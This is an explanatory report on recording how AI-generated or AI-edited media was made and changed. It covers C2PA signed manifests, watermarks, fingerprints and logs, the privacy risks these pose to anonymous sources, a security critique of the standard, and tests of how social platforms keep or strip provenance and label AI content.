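# Tracing How AI-Generated Content Was Made and Changed, and What It Costs in Privacy and Anonymity

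## What it means to record how a piece of content was changed

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and what people and tools did to it afterwards. For a photograph, video, sound recording or text, the record may name the camera or AI model that produced it, the programs that altered it and in what order, and sometimes the people who used them. Cameras have long written such information into image files, where anyone can change it. Newer schemes are designed to make the record harder to alter or lose, and generative AI has given them a new purpose. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material that keeps changing as it circulates. If they are right, sorting pictures into authentic and fake will become less and less informative, and the history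 of each picture will matter more.

Suppose a factory employee photographs a fire door that someone has chained shut behind a row of presses. To protect four colleagues who appear in the picture, the employee uploads it to a hosted AI tool and uses the tool to blur their faces. The tool runs on a company's servers and requires an account. The employee sends the result to a newsroom, where an editor crops out the left-hand side to make the door more prominent. The newsroom then posts the picture on a social media platform.

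In a second branch of the case, a stranger, here called the forger, saves the published picture and opens it at home in an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. The forger adds an injured worker lying in front of the door, an accident that never happened, and posts the new version. AI has altered both of the pictures now circulating, but only the forger's shows something false.

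### Where the record can live

A record of the blur or the crop can sit in the file, in the picture itself or on somebody's server.

In the file, the record is metadata, which is data about the picture stored alongside it. Signing the metadata helps protect it against tampering. The program that writes the record computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, adds the hash to the record and signs the whole record with a secret key. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are publicly called Content Credentials. Under this standard, each tool can add a signed record of its own step. The blurring tool would sign a statement that an AI system altered certain regions at a certain time, and the newsroom's editing program, if it supports the standard, would sign another for the crop.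 A valid signature lets a reader check who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false. Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. The blurring tool changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The pattern stays with the picture when the file around it changes. A zero-bit watermark shows only that it is present, while a multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as an identifier that a service can use to look up a fuller record. Detection is probabilistic, so false alarms and misses occur. As Young and colleagues point out, someone who works out the algorithm can also add the mark to a picture that shouldn't have it.

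A record kept on a server is a log or a fingerprint. The company behind the blurring tool may log which account sent the photograph, when, and what came back. The platform can keep its own log of the newsroom's and the forger's posts. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks. The company stores it and compares it with the code of any picture brought in later. Small edits barely change the code, so a recompressed copy should still match, but a tightly cropped one may not. Two different pictures can also have the same code, which is why Young and colleagues want a person to check the matches. Neither kind of record travels with the picture, and both need a registry database that somebody has to run, as IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for metadata, notes.

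| Record | Where it lives | What it survives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file | Copying of the intact file. A screenshot removes it, and so do some platforms on upload. | Anyone who has the file and a checking tool |
| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or wording | Format changes and most routine processing, but not a skilled attempt to remove it | Whoever has the detector: the provider alone, selected partners or the public |
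| Fingerprint | In a provider's database | Loss of every mark in the file, and small edits | Whoever runs the database or may query it |
| Log | On a provider's or platform's server | Anything that happens to the file, until the operator deletes the entry | The operator, and anyone who can make the operator hand it over |

Since each record fails in a different way, providers combine them. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint could give for one file after attacks and errors. In 20 of them, a checker could say with high confidence that the file was the one its maker had signed. All 20 required a signed record that matched the file exactly, either still attached or recovered from the provider's store through the watermark. Even the newsroom editor's crop breaks that match, because the picture is no longer the one in the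 blurring tool's record. Unless the editing program signs a new record, the honestly edited picture falls into the same low-confidence group as the forged one.

### Was AI involved, which tools did what, and who did it?

People debating these records tend to confuse those three questions, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, 43 of them bills or laws, dating from January 2022 to January 2025. It notes that people sometimes use "AI watermarking" to refer to hidden watermarks, metadata tags and after-the-fact detectors alike. Six of the bills did not define AI. Lawmakers who have not settled on a mechanism will find it hard to decide what it is for, and in the factory case the purposes quickly diverge.

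Whether AI was involved is the easiest thing to record, since a zero-bit watermark is enough, but it is also the least informative here because AI was involved in both pictures. In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that such a binary label lumps legitimate uses in with bad ones, and he gives non-native English speakers and some disabled people as examples of legitimate users. The label can also do harm. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial change to a real photograph with a generative tool so that the tool watermarks the result. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports a genuine picture as AI-generated or AI-modified. The factory's managers would not need to mount this attack, because the employee has already used such a tool to hide the faces.

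Recording which tools did what means recording the operations and their order. If readers can see that an AI system blurred four regions, that an editor then cropped the frame and that no edit changed the door, the managers' objection is much weaker. A watermark usually can't hold this much information, so the record is kept mainly in signed metadata. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where in the picture the edits occurred and, when possible, small previews of the input images. In this case, a preview of the employee's original would reveal the four faces that the blur was there to hide.

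The picture alone can't show which person did it. Identifying them requires either a name that the signer put in the record or a log that ties an identifier to an account. Attribution can also be partial. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines a photographer documenting human rights abuses who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency would prefer to be unable to identify her, so that nobody can force it to. Similarly, it would help the newsroom's readers to know that the picture came from someone who works in the factory, but they don't need the name.

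### System and personal provenance data

In comments on the second draft of the EU's code of practice for marking AI content, the human rights group WITNESS proposed terms to distinguish records of tools from records of people. System provenance data is information about tools, models, operations and their order. Personal provenance data (WITNESS writes "personal or contextual") is information that leads back to a person, a source file or identifying circumstances.

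In the factory case, the blurring tool's name and model version, the operation "blur" and the fact that the crop came afterwards are all system provenance data. The personal provenance data are the employee's name and account number, the unblurred original (a source file) and the factory's location, if the phone recorded it. For the newsroom's crop, the draft that WITNESS marked up includes a recommendation to record only that a human carried out the operation, which documents the step without identifying the editor.

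Some data fields are hard to classify as either system or personal. A timestamp looks like system provenance data, and the final EU text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), encourages providers to include one next to the names of the system and the company. But if the photograph was blurred at 2.40 in the morning, minutes after it was taken, and six people were on the night shift, the timestamp narrows the search to those six. The group of people who could have produced a piece of content is its anonymity set, and seemingly harmless technical details can shrink it. Sorting data fields into system and personal is a sensible default, but it can fail in a small workplace.

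### The conflict

A record that would identify the forger can also identify the employee. Suppose every hosted tool hid an account number in each picture it returned, and every company kept a list of its account holders. If the forger had used such a tool, an investigator could read the number and ask the company for the name. The investigator or the factory's lawyers could identify the employee the same way from the picture of the door. The tool adds the number during editing, before anyone can tell whether the user is protecting colleagues or inventing an accident.

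The outcome is worse if the forger works at home on an open model, which requires no account and leaves no provider's log. The only number that might remain in the forged picture is the one the hosted tool wrote when the employee blurred the faces. That number may well be gone, since Young and colleagues cite research in which AI image editing destroyed watermarks built to withstand ordinary distortion. If it has survived, anyone tracing the forgery will be led to the employee.

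The danger does not depend on AI either. Techdirt quotes a WITNESS scenario in which a documentary film-maker submits a clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. Her production software has attached her account details by default, and "her name travels with the file".

WITNESS would resolve the conflict by making system provenance data mandatory and protecting personal provenance data by default. The newsroom could then show what happened to its picture, and that the forger's version differs from it, without naming anyone. But nobody could find the forger from the record alone. How much accountability this gives up depends on how many forgers use accounts that can be traced to them, since those who run open models escape under either rule.

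The final text of the Commission's Code tells providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the signed metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, but it makes most of the system provenance data optional. WITNESS had objected to the same arrangement in the draft, arguing that a single optional package protects privacy but weakens accountability. Logging is also optional, and in the Code it means only storing a copy of the output to check whether the provider's system produced it. Providers who sign the Code and keep such copies must respect the protection of journalists' sources.

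### Who wants what

The EU, China and California have passed laws requiring AI output to be marked so that people can recognise it. California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. AI providers have to build the marks and the detectors, and their default settings determine much of what a record contains. C2PA, which Microsoft helped to found, writes the standard for signed metadata and keeps the list of signers that checking tools should trust.

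Human rights and privacy groups want people to be able to prove that a picture is authentic without endangering those behind it. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) presents a report with seven scenarios of misuse that around thirty experts reviewed. Kaye and Dixon (2025) examined the C2PA standard for the World Privacy Forum in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. WITNESS is also a member of the C2PA coalition, which drew on WITNESS's work for its own assessment of possible harms.

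Developers who publish open models for others to run and alter freely give up control over whether a marking step stays in place. Some, such as the French company Mistral, are also providers. Mistral announced on 2 December 2026, in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, that its own app would add watermarks and C2PA metadata by default, while developers who build on its models through its programming interface have to switch them on. It had already released an open-source watermarking tool. The European Commission's voluntary Code commits most providers who sign it to forbid, in their terms of use or documentation, the removal of marks, but signatories who release under open-source licences need only alert users to good practice. WITNESS had asked for a mark built into the weights during training, so that even a picture made at home would carry it, but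 conceded that heavy retraining or merging models can defeat such marks.

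## How a C2PA file records each edit

Signed metadata is the only record described so far that can carry a picture's history, tool by tool, to anyone who holds the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out the rules for writing and checking it. That version came out in January, and version 2.4 followed in April.

### From statements to a signature

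The basic unit is the assertion, a single labelled statement about a file. One assertion may hold the make of the camera, another a small preview of the picture, another the list of operations that a program carried out. The program that writes the record, which C2PA calls the claim generator, packs the assertions for one step into a manifest:

1. It writes the assertions and computes a hash of each, with a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different pieces of data with the same hash.
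2. It includes one assertion called the hard binding, which contains a hash of the file's own bytes and so ties the record to this file and no other.
3. It lists all the assertions, each with its hash, in a claim, which also contains the program's name.
4. It signs the claim together with its X.509 certificate. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce it. The certificate, of the same type that websites use, is an issuing authority's confirmation of whose public key it is.

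Let A₁ to Aₙ be the assertions, H the hash function and k the private key. The claim is C = (program, H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ)) and the signature is S = Sign(k, C). If A₁ is the hard binding, it contains H(file), so anyone who changes a pixel must also change A₁ to match. That changes H(A₁) and therefore C, so S is no longer valid. Only someone with k can make a new signature.

The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest that contains the hash is normally stored inside the file. The program therefore reserves a gap for the manifest, hashes everything outside the gap and then fills in the manifest. C2PA calls such a gap an exclusion range. A program may also exclude other parts of the file, such as the ordinary metadata where phones store a location.

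The claim sorts assertions into two lists. The signer vouches for the assertions on the "created" list. The "gathered" list holds assertions from other sources, such as a description a person typed in. The signature protects these against later changes, but the signer does not vouch for them. Since version 2.3, a program may also put entries about edits on the gathered list.

The signer is normally a product or its maker. C2PA's list of trusted certificate issuers covers hardware and software, so the signatures on the factory picture would lead to the phone, the blurring tool and the newsroom's editing program. A named person or organisation appears only if someone adds an optional identity assertion.

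### Three steps, three manifests

C2PA recommends that software makers write a manifest at significant events, such as creating a file or exporting it from an editing program, and otherwise as rarely as possible, because signing takes effort and may require online services. If the employee's phone signs its photographs and both the blurring tool and the newsroom's program support the standard, the published picture would contain three manifests.

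| Step | Signer | Actions | Earlier file | The hard binding covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The phone or its maker | Created | None | The original photograph |
| Blurring | The company behind the AI tool | Opened, edited | The original photograph, with the capture manifest | The blurred picture |
| Crop | The newsroom's editing program | Opened, cropped | The blurred picture, with the two earlier manifests | The cropped picture |

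The capture manifest would also contain details of the phone, a preview of the photograph and, if the phone recorded it, the factory's location. The blurring manifest could add the name of the AI system and the regions it changed. The crop manifest could add a preview of the final picture.

The "opened" action links the manifests. A standard manifest, which a program writes when the content is new or has changed, must begin its history with either "created" or "opened". An "opened" action has to point to an ingredient assertion that marks an earlier file as the parent and contains a hash of that file's manifest and a hash of its signature. The program should also copy the earlier manifests into the new file. A file can have only one parent but any number of other ingredients. If the editor had pasted a map into the corner, the program would have recorded a "placed" action and listed the map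 as a component.

Copying the manifests forward also copies the preview of the unblurred photograph, unless somebody redacts it, which means removing it and leaving a visible note of the removal.

C2PA provides the update manifest for additions that don't change the picture. The newsroom could use one to record that it published the picture, or to add a time-stamp if the phone was offline when it signed. An update manifest has no hard binding of its own. It refers to exactly one parent and may list only four kinds of action: opening, publishing, redacting and editing metadata. Somebody could remove an update manifest that only adds information and the file would still pass every check, because the older manifest doesn't refer to it. Removing the crop manifest would make the file fail, because the cropped pixels don't match the hash in the blurring manifest.

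### How much an action entry reveals

An action entry names an operation. It can also name the software used, mark the affected region and indicate that an AI system was the source, but most of these details are optional. If a blurring tool includes them, the entry shows where the AI changed the picture. A tool that records only the minimum may write just "edited", whether it blurred part of the picture or painted an injured worker onto the floor.

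One manifest can also cover a long editing session. If the newsroom's program signs only at export, it may record an hour of retouching as a handful of entries and lose the versions in between. Version 2.3 therefore began recommending that every list of actions include a field stating whether the list is complete. Readers have to trust the signer's answer, because the file contains nothing to check it against.

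### Checking the chain

A validator, a program that checks C2PA files, starts from the active manifest, which is the last one in the file. In this example, that is the manifest for the crop.

The validator first looks for a time-stamp. When a program signs a claim, it can send a hash of the signature to an independent time-stamping authority, which signs a statement that the signature existed at a given moment. If the time-stamp is valid, the certificate only has to have been in force at that moment; otherwise, it has to be in force when the validator checks it. The time-stamp dates the signature and doesn't prove when someone took the photograph.

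The validator then checks the signature and follows the certificate back to its issuer. The signature counts as trusted only if the issuer, or a higher authority that vouches for it, is on a list the validator uses. Validators must include the C2PA Trust List, introduced in 2024, but they may add other lists, and C2PA advises them to let users do so too. Users may also keep a private address book of individual signers. The anonymous overview *The C2PA standard* reports that an earlier trust list was frozen on 1 January 2026, so the result for an older file may depend on whether the validator still uses that list.

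An issuer can also revoke a certificate, for example after someone steals the key. Validators can check whether a certificate has been revoked by querying its issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The signing program can also request this status in advance and store the response in the file.

The validator then recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim. It rejects the manifest if it contains an assertion that the claim doesn't list. It also hashes the file outside the exclusion ranges and compares the result with the hard binding. If the active manifest is an update manifest, the validator goes back through the parents to the nearest standard manifest and uses the hard binding there.

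Finally, the validator works back through the ingredients, then through their ingredients, until it reaches files with no earlier manifest. It can't compare the older manifests with the pixels they describe, because those pixels are no longer in the file. Only the newsroom's program could compare the blurred picture with its manifest, when the editor opened it. C2PA therefore requires each program to validate any file it uses as an ingredient and to store the results in the new manifest.

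If nobody has redacted an ingredient, the validator can repeat the checks of its signature, time-stamp, revocation status and assertions. It can also use a faster method, which is to compare the hash of the old manifest with the one recorded in the next manifest and rely on the stored results. A validator that uses the faster method is trusting the newsroom's program to have checked the AI company's signature properly.

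C2PA distinguishes between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. A well-formed manifest is valid if its signature holds, its certificate was in force and the validator has found no revocation that applies. A valid manifest is trusted if its certificate leads to an issuer on one of the validator's lists. The word "trusted" refers to the signer and does not mean that the picture is accurate.

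### When a link is missing

If the employee's phone doesn't sign its photographs, the blurring tool still records that it opened a file, but that file has no manifest. The validator then reports an ingredient of unknown provenance, which is an informational message and not a failure. Readers learn that the AI company received a picture and blurred parts of it, but they get no signed information about where the picture came from.

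If the phone signs but the blurring tool doesn't support the standard, the result depends on how the tool handles the old manifest. If the tool keeps it, the pixels no longer match and validation fails. C2PA notes that the mismatch doesn't show whether someone altered the picture or the manifest belongs to another file, so an innocent blur and a malicious alteration get the same result. If the tool drops the manifest, as many programs do when they save a new copy, the newsroom's program finds no history. Its own manifest then begins with an ingredient of unknown provenance, and the use of AI disappears from the record without any error.

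A signature from an unlisted signer can be mathematically valid and match the content, but it doesn't establish who the signer is. The name in the claim is only text that the program wrote about itself, and anyone can issue themselves a certificate and call their program whatever they like. A certificate chain to a listed issuer connects the signature to a known company.

A missing manifest is not evidence that a file is fake. The standard is voluntary, and a photograph from an older phone that doesn't support it looks the same as one that has lost its manifest.

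### What a valid chain proves

If all three manifests pass every check and lead to listed issuers, the chain shows that the holders of those three keys made those statements, that the picture's pixels are the ones the last signer signed, and that the last signer linked the picture to the earlier manifests. Readers who trust the phone maker, the AI company and the maker of the editing program can then reject a manager's claim that an unknown person put the picture together last week.

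A valid C2PA manifest doesn't show that the scene in a photo is real. A phone that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a fake picture on a screen. A forged image can also acquire a valid manifest. Suppose a forger uses an open model at home to add an injured worker to a photo, then opens the result in an editing program that supports C2PA and exports it. The program will sign a manifest that lists an "opened" action, an ingredient of unknown provenance and perhaps a crop. That manifest will pass every check, and its statements will all be true.

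A valid chain also does not show that every step was recorded. C2PA recommends copying in the manifests of ingredients but does not require it. A dishonest signer could record "created" for a picture that someone else made, or import one picture and sign a different one as its cropped version. The published file does not contain the earlier picture's pixels, so a reader could not detect the switch from that file alone.

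C2PA (2025) acknowledged that provenance is not always complete and that Content Credentials do not judge whether content is true. The specification aims only to establish whether assertions belong to the file, have the right form and have not been tampered with.

### The April 2026 critique

These limits follow from the design. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) make the more serious charge that the format does not reliably achieve even its narrower aims. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, analysed the core protocols with formal methods (mathematical models of what an attacker can do), and tested products.

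They identify two of C2PA's own security goals: detecting tampering with the credentials and detecting changes to the hashed part of the file. They add three that they consider essential for any such system: signing tools and validators should agree on the time, validators should agree with one another, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They judge that C2PA achieves none of the five and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

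Golaszewski and colleagues object that validators don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. They are largely right about the wording of version 2.3. A validator must process any OCSP response stored in the file, but asking the issuer online is optional, and a validator that doesn't ask only has to note this in its results. Someone with a stolen key can therefore leave out the stored response, and a validator that doesn't go online will accept the signature until the certificate expires.

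Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found months later that Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

C2PA made the online query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that certificate revocation lists would protect privacy better. A validator that downloads an issuer's whole list doesn't reveal which entry it needs. C2PA forbids signing programs to use such lists, saying that they are large and that validators would have to download one for every issuer. This practical objection doesn't resolve the security problem.

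The critique counts this flaw against all five goals because a stolen key lets an attacker sign anything. The flaw matters less when the key is safe, since an attacker without a key still can't change the claim, the assertions or the hashed bytes unnoticed.

The time-stamp covers the signature but isn't part of what the signer signs, so anyone can remove it and obtain a new one for the same signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this, and the validators they tried didn't detect the change. Version 2.3 still stores the time-stamp in a part of the signature block that the signer doesn't sign, so this weakness remains.

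The specification limits the damage. An honest authority stamps the current time, so an attacker can make a signature look newer but not older. However, validators don't have to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked, which would matter if someone stole its key. Once another program has added the file as an ingredient and signed, the new manifest includes a hash of the old signature block, including its time stamp, so a replaced stamp no longer matches. This leaves only the date on the active manifest exposed. If the newsroom signed its crop on Tuesday and the managers removed the chain on Friday, the managers could circulate a copy stamped on Saturday and point out that the door was open by then. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting time evidence into a signed assertion instead.

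An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. In C2PA's introductory example of a camera photograph, the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Under C2PA's detailed rules, however, a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. C2PA encourages time-stamps but does not require them. A publisher can prevent this failure by adding one before the certificate expires, either at signing or later through an update manifest.

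**Unprotected metadata.** Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had put the location in an exclusion range, which the hash doesn't cover, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA advises programs to include such metadata in the hash where possible, and it makes signers responsible for a location only if they put it in a created assertion. Under those rules, no signer vouched for this location, but a reader who sees it next to a successful check is unlikely to know that.

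Version 2.3 requires validators to report when a file excludes more than the manifest from its main hash, but the report is only an informational code, which helps only if the tool shows it to the user. Exclusion ranges exist partly so that people can later remove location data for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures for that purpose, which would let the main hash cover the whole file.

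Researchers who ran the same image through several widely used validation tools found that one could call it valid and another invalid. The tools also disagreed on whether AI had generated an image. The specification deliberately allows some of this variation. A validator needs to support only one version of the specification, may ignore elements it doesn't recognise and can use additional trust lists. Version 2.3 added optional fields for recording which version of the specification and which trust list a program used. These fields make disagreements easier to explain but don't prevent them. Even validators that use the same version and trust lists can reach opposite verdicts, because revocation checks are optional.

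C2PA also runs a conformance programme that certifies products. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification relies largely on companies' own reports, does not examine source code or how the product works, and sets no security requirements for validators. Several tools in their examples are certified. Certification is therefore weak evidence that a validator will catch a bad file.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still regard C2PA as a promising idea and ask for mandatory revocation checks, dates that nobody can replace, consistent verdicts and independent security audits. They also want more careful publicity, because promotional material and statements by supporters have sometimes promised more than the standard delivers.

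### Adoption in late 2026

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This self-reported figure counts organisations, not the share of pictures in circulation that have a manifest or the number of people who look at one. *The C2PA standard* describes the format as the only provenance specification with meaningful adoption across industries, but finds that only "a small but growing set" of browsers and platforms for the general public use it. On this account, adoption is further along among tools that write the records than in the places where ordinary readers would see them.

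Support among cameras and phones is uneven. Google's Pixel 10 Pro is a certified product, while Nikon added signing to a camera and then had to revoke its certificate. Apple is now engaging with content authenticity efforts, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026). For the factory employee, the phone model determines whether the chain begins at capture or only at the first edit.

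Among companies that make editing and AI generation tools, Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all take part in the coalition. Mistral, which also releases open models, now attaches C2PA metadata by default. Version 2.3 of the standard added rules for live video and for plain text, where the manifest is stored in characters that don't show on screen.

Publishers are at an earlier stage. *Content Credentials*, from the UK's Government Communications, announced a trial in October 2026 meant to help people recognise genuine government material. For the website software Drupal, TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* describes an early test version that fixes several flaws that could make the checker reach a wrong verdict on a signed file, though important limitations remain. Japanese broadcasters face a more basic problem because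 they can't carry the records over the broadcast signal, as Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) reported for ITmedia after the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo. A manifest can accompany the same footage online, but viewers watching on air receive only the pictures and sound.

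## How the record is lost in sharing and found again

If the newsroom posts the factory picture with all three manifests intact, people who see it on the social media platform will probably receive a copy with none, even if nobody attacks the file.

### Ordinary ways to lose a manifest

Platforms rarely serve the file a user uploaded. Their software decodes the picture, resizes it for different screens and compresses it again into new files. The manifest sits in a separate block beside the image data, and software that doesn't recognise the block leaves it out. Copying the block would not be enough, because recompression breaks the hard binding. To carry the history forward, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for the compressed copy, as the newsroom's editing program did for the crop. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. They also want platforms to let users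 download the complete manifest, since a feed has room only for a short label.

A screenshot has the same effect, because the phone saves a new picture of its screen without any of the original file's metadata. Many messaging apps compress pictures before sending them, much as platforms do. Even saving a file can remove the record. When a reporter for The Decoder saved a clip made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the file from Sora's download button had its Content Credentials, but the file from the browser's "Save as" command did not.

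### What platforms keep and what they show

A platform can use a manifest to label a post and still delete the manifest, so counting labels doesn't show whether the records survived.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms keep a video's credentials and tell viewers that it is AI-generated. The newspaper generated one video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight deleted the credentials, even though Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and its notice ("Altered or synthetic content") didn't mention AI. One clip is a small sample, but every platform treated its credentials the same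 way.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has run larger tests of labelling. In October 2025 it reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts of AI images and videos. Google and Meta regularly missed content made with their own tools. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best two still labelled only 67%. Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it.

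IPTC traced many of the misses to mismatched metadata. Meta's generator records how a picture originated in a standard field of the ordinary metadata. OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification. Instagram apparently checked only the ordinary field, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked both but recognised OpenAI's simpler manifests and not Google's. IPTC therefore recommends that AI tools write the statement in both places. Not every miss is a technical fault. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that some platforms read the data for internal purposes and don't display it.

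Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran the most recent test on 21 September. They asked ten AI tools for a photorealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools produce only one of the two, so this gave them 17 files, 15 of which carried machine-readable marks. They posted the files from an empty account, and 24 hours later the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

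| Platform | AI items labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | AI items labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The tests used different tools and the second was small, so the two columns give only a rough measure of progress. Instagram's jump is still too large to dismiss. In September it labelled every file from OpenAI and Google, so it probably now reads marks it ignored in March. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, although both had valid C2PA data and TikTok lists C2PA among its detection methods. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark, perhaps using an internal detection system that it has announced without giving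 details.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can detect survived. TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded files, as ordinary metadata and as C2PA data, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. This is better than the complete loss that the Post found a year earlier, but TikTok's label doesn't replace the original history. Someone who saw that label on the factory picture would learn that AI was involved, but not that it had only blurred four faces.

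Ordinary posts are labeled less often than test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake", and examined 500 of them by hand. Only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes in risky contexts had a platform label. Some of the rest had probably passed through other apps that removed their marks, while others may never have had any. The researchers can't tell which, and identifying AI-generated content by eye is uncertain.

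### How a stripped copy can lead back to its manifest

A manifest can also be stored outside the file, in what C2PA calls a manifest repository. When a copy has been stripped of its manifest, a checker can find the right entry through a soft binding, which is either an identifier in a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. A soft binding is meant to keep working after compression, resizing and screenshots, whereas the hard binding fails if one byte changes.

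C2PA publishes a standard interface for the lookup, but a tool has to prepare the picture before it is shared. The blurring tool, for example, would hide an identifier in the pixels, record the identifier and the watermarking method in an assertion, sign the manifest and put a copy in a repository. It has to add the watermark before signing, because the watermark alters the pixels that the hard binding covers. A tool that adds a watermark later has to sign another manifest.

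Someone who later finds a copy without a manifest can recover the record as follows:

1. The checking program looks for a watermark, using a method from C2PA's list of supported ones, or computes the picture's fingerprint.
2. It sends the result and the name of the method to a repository. A program that can't do the first step may upload the whole picture instead.
3. The repository returns the identifiers of any manifests that match, ten at most unless the program asks for more. It can add a score from 0 to 100 for the strength of each match, and the address of another repository if the manifest is stored there.
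4. The program fetches the manifest, normally together with the earlier manifests in the chain.
5. It validates the signatures in the usual way and compares the recovered record with the picture at hand.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working system in which a program reads the identifier from a picture's TrustMark watermark and uses it to retrieve manifest identifiers from Adobe's store.

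The same method can repair a gap before publication. C2PA describes a company that receives a signed file from a freelance journalist and has to process it with old software that drops manifests. The company first adds a watermark and stores the manifest in its own repository. Afterward, a newer program reads the watermark, fetches the manifest and lists it as an ingredient in a new manifest, so the final file's history reaches back to the journalist.

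In the factory case, the recovered record depends on who added the watermark. If only the blurring tool did, a reader who checks a screenshot from the platform will recover the manifest for the blurred picture. That manifest won't include the newsroom's crop, which was made after the tool added the watermark. To make the crop recoverable too, the newsroom would need to add its own watermark, but Young and colleagues warn that detection errors increase when a picture has several watermarks. Recovery can also bring back more than the newsroom intended, including the preview of the unblurred faces if nobody has redacted it.

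### Why use a watermark and a fingerprint together?

A watermark identifier points to one record, so two photographs of the same door can have different identifiers even if they look almost the same. But somebody has to add the watermark in advance, and it has to survive sharing. A skilled attacker can also copy it onto another picture, and the checking program would then find a genuine manifest that belongs to something else.

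A fingerprint avoids these problems, and a provider can compute one even for a photograph already in circulation. But matching fingerprints is approximate, so a search may return several similar pictures.

C2PA proposes storing a fingerprint of the picture in the manifest and using the watermark to find the manifest. The program reads the watermark, fetches the manifest, computes a new fingerprint from the picture it is checking and compares it with the stored one. If someone has copied the factory picture's watermark onto a photograph of a beach, the fingerprints will differ and the program can reject the match.

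This check is better at catching a transplanted watermark than at catching a small edit. Young and colleagues point out that a minor change can alter a picture's meaning without altering its fingerprint. Adding a worker lying in front of the fire door would probably change the fingerprint, but putting a new date on a safety notice might not. A person who looks at the preview in the recovered manifest has a better chance of noticing the new date.

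### Where recovery fails

Many files carry no identifier that could be used to look up a lost record. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools and could detect a hidden watermark only in files from Google's, OpenAI's and Runway's, in each case Google's SynthID. Files from the other seven had metadata, a visible logo or both. Even a hidden watermark doesn't help if it is zero-bit, meaning that it can be detected but carries no data. It can survive a screenshot intact, but it can't be used to find the list of edits.

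The record can also be lost when a copy is damaged. Heavy compression, tight cropping and repeated sharing make a watermark harder to read, and editing with an AI system can erase it. Some material is difficult to mark. According to Young and colleagues, no robust technique exists for images made only of pure black and pure white, such as some scanned documents, and text watermarks perform poorly on short passages.

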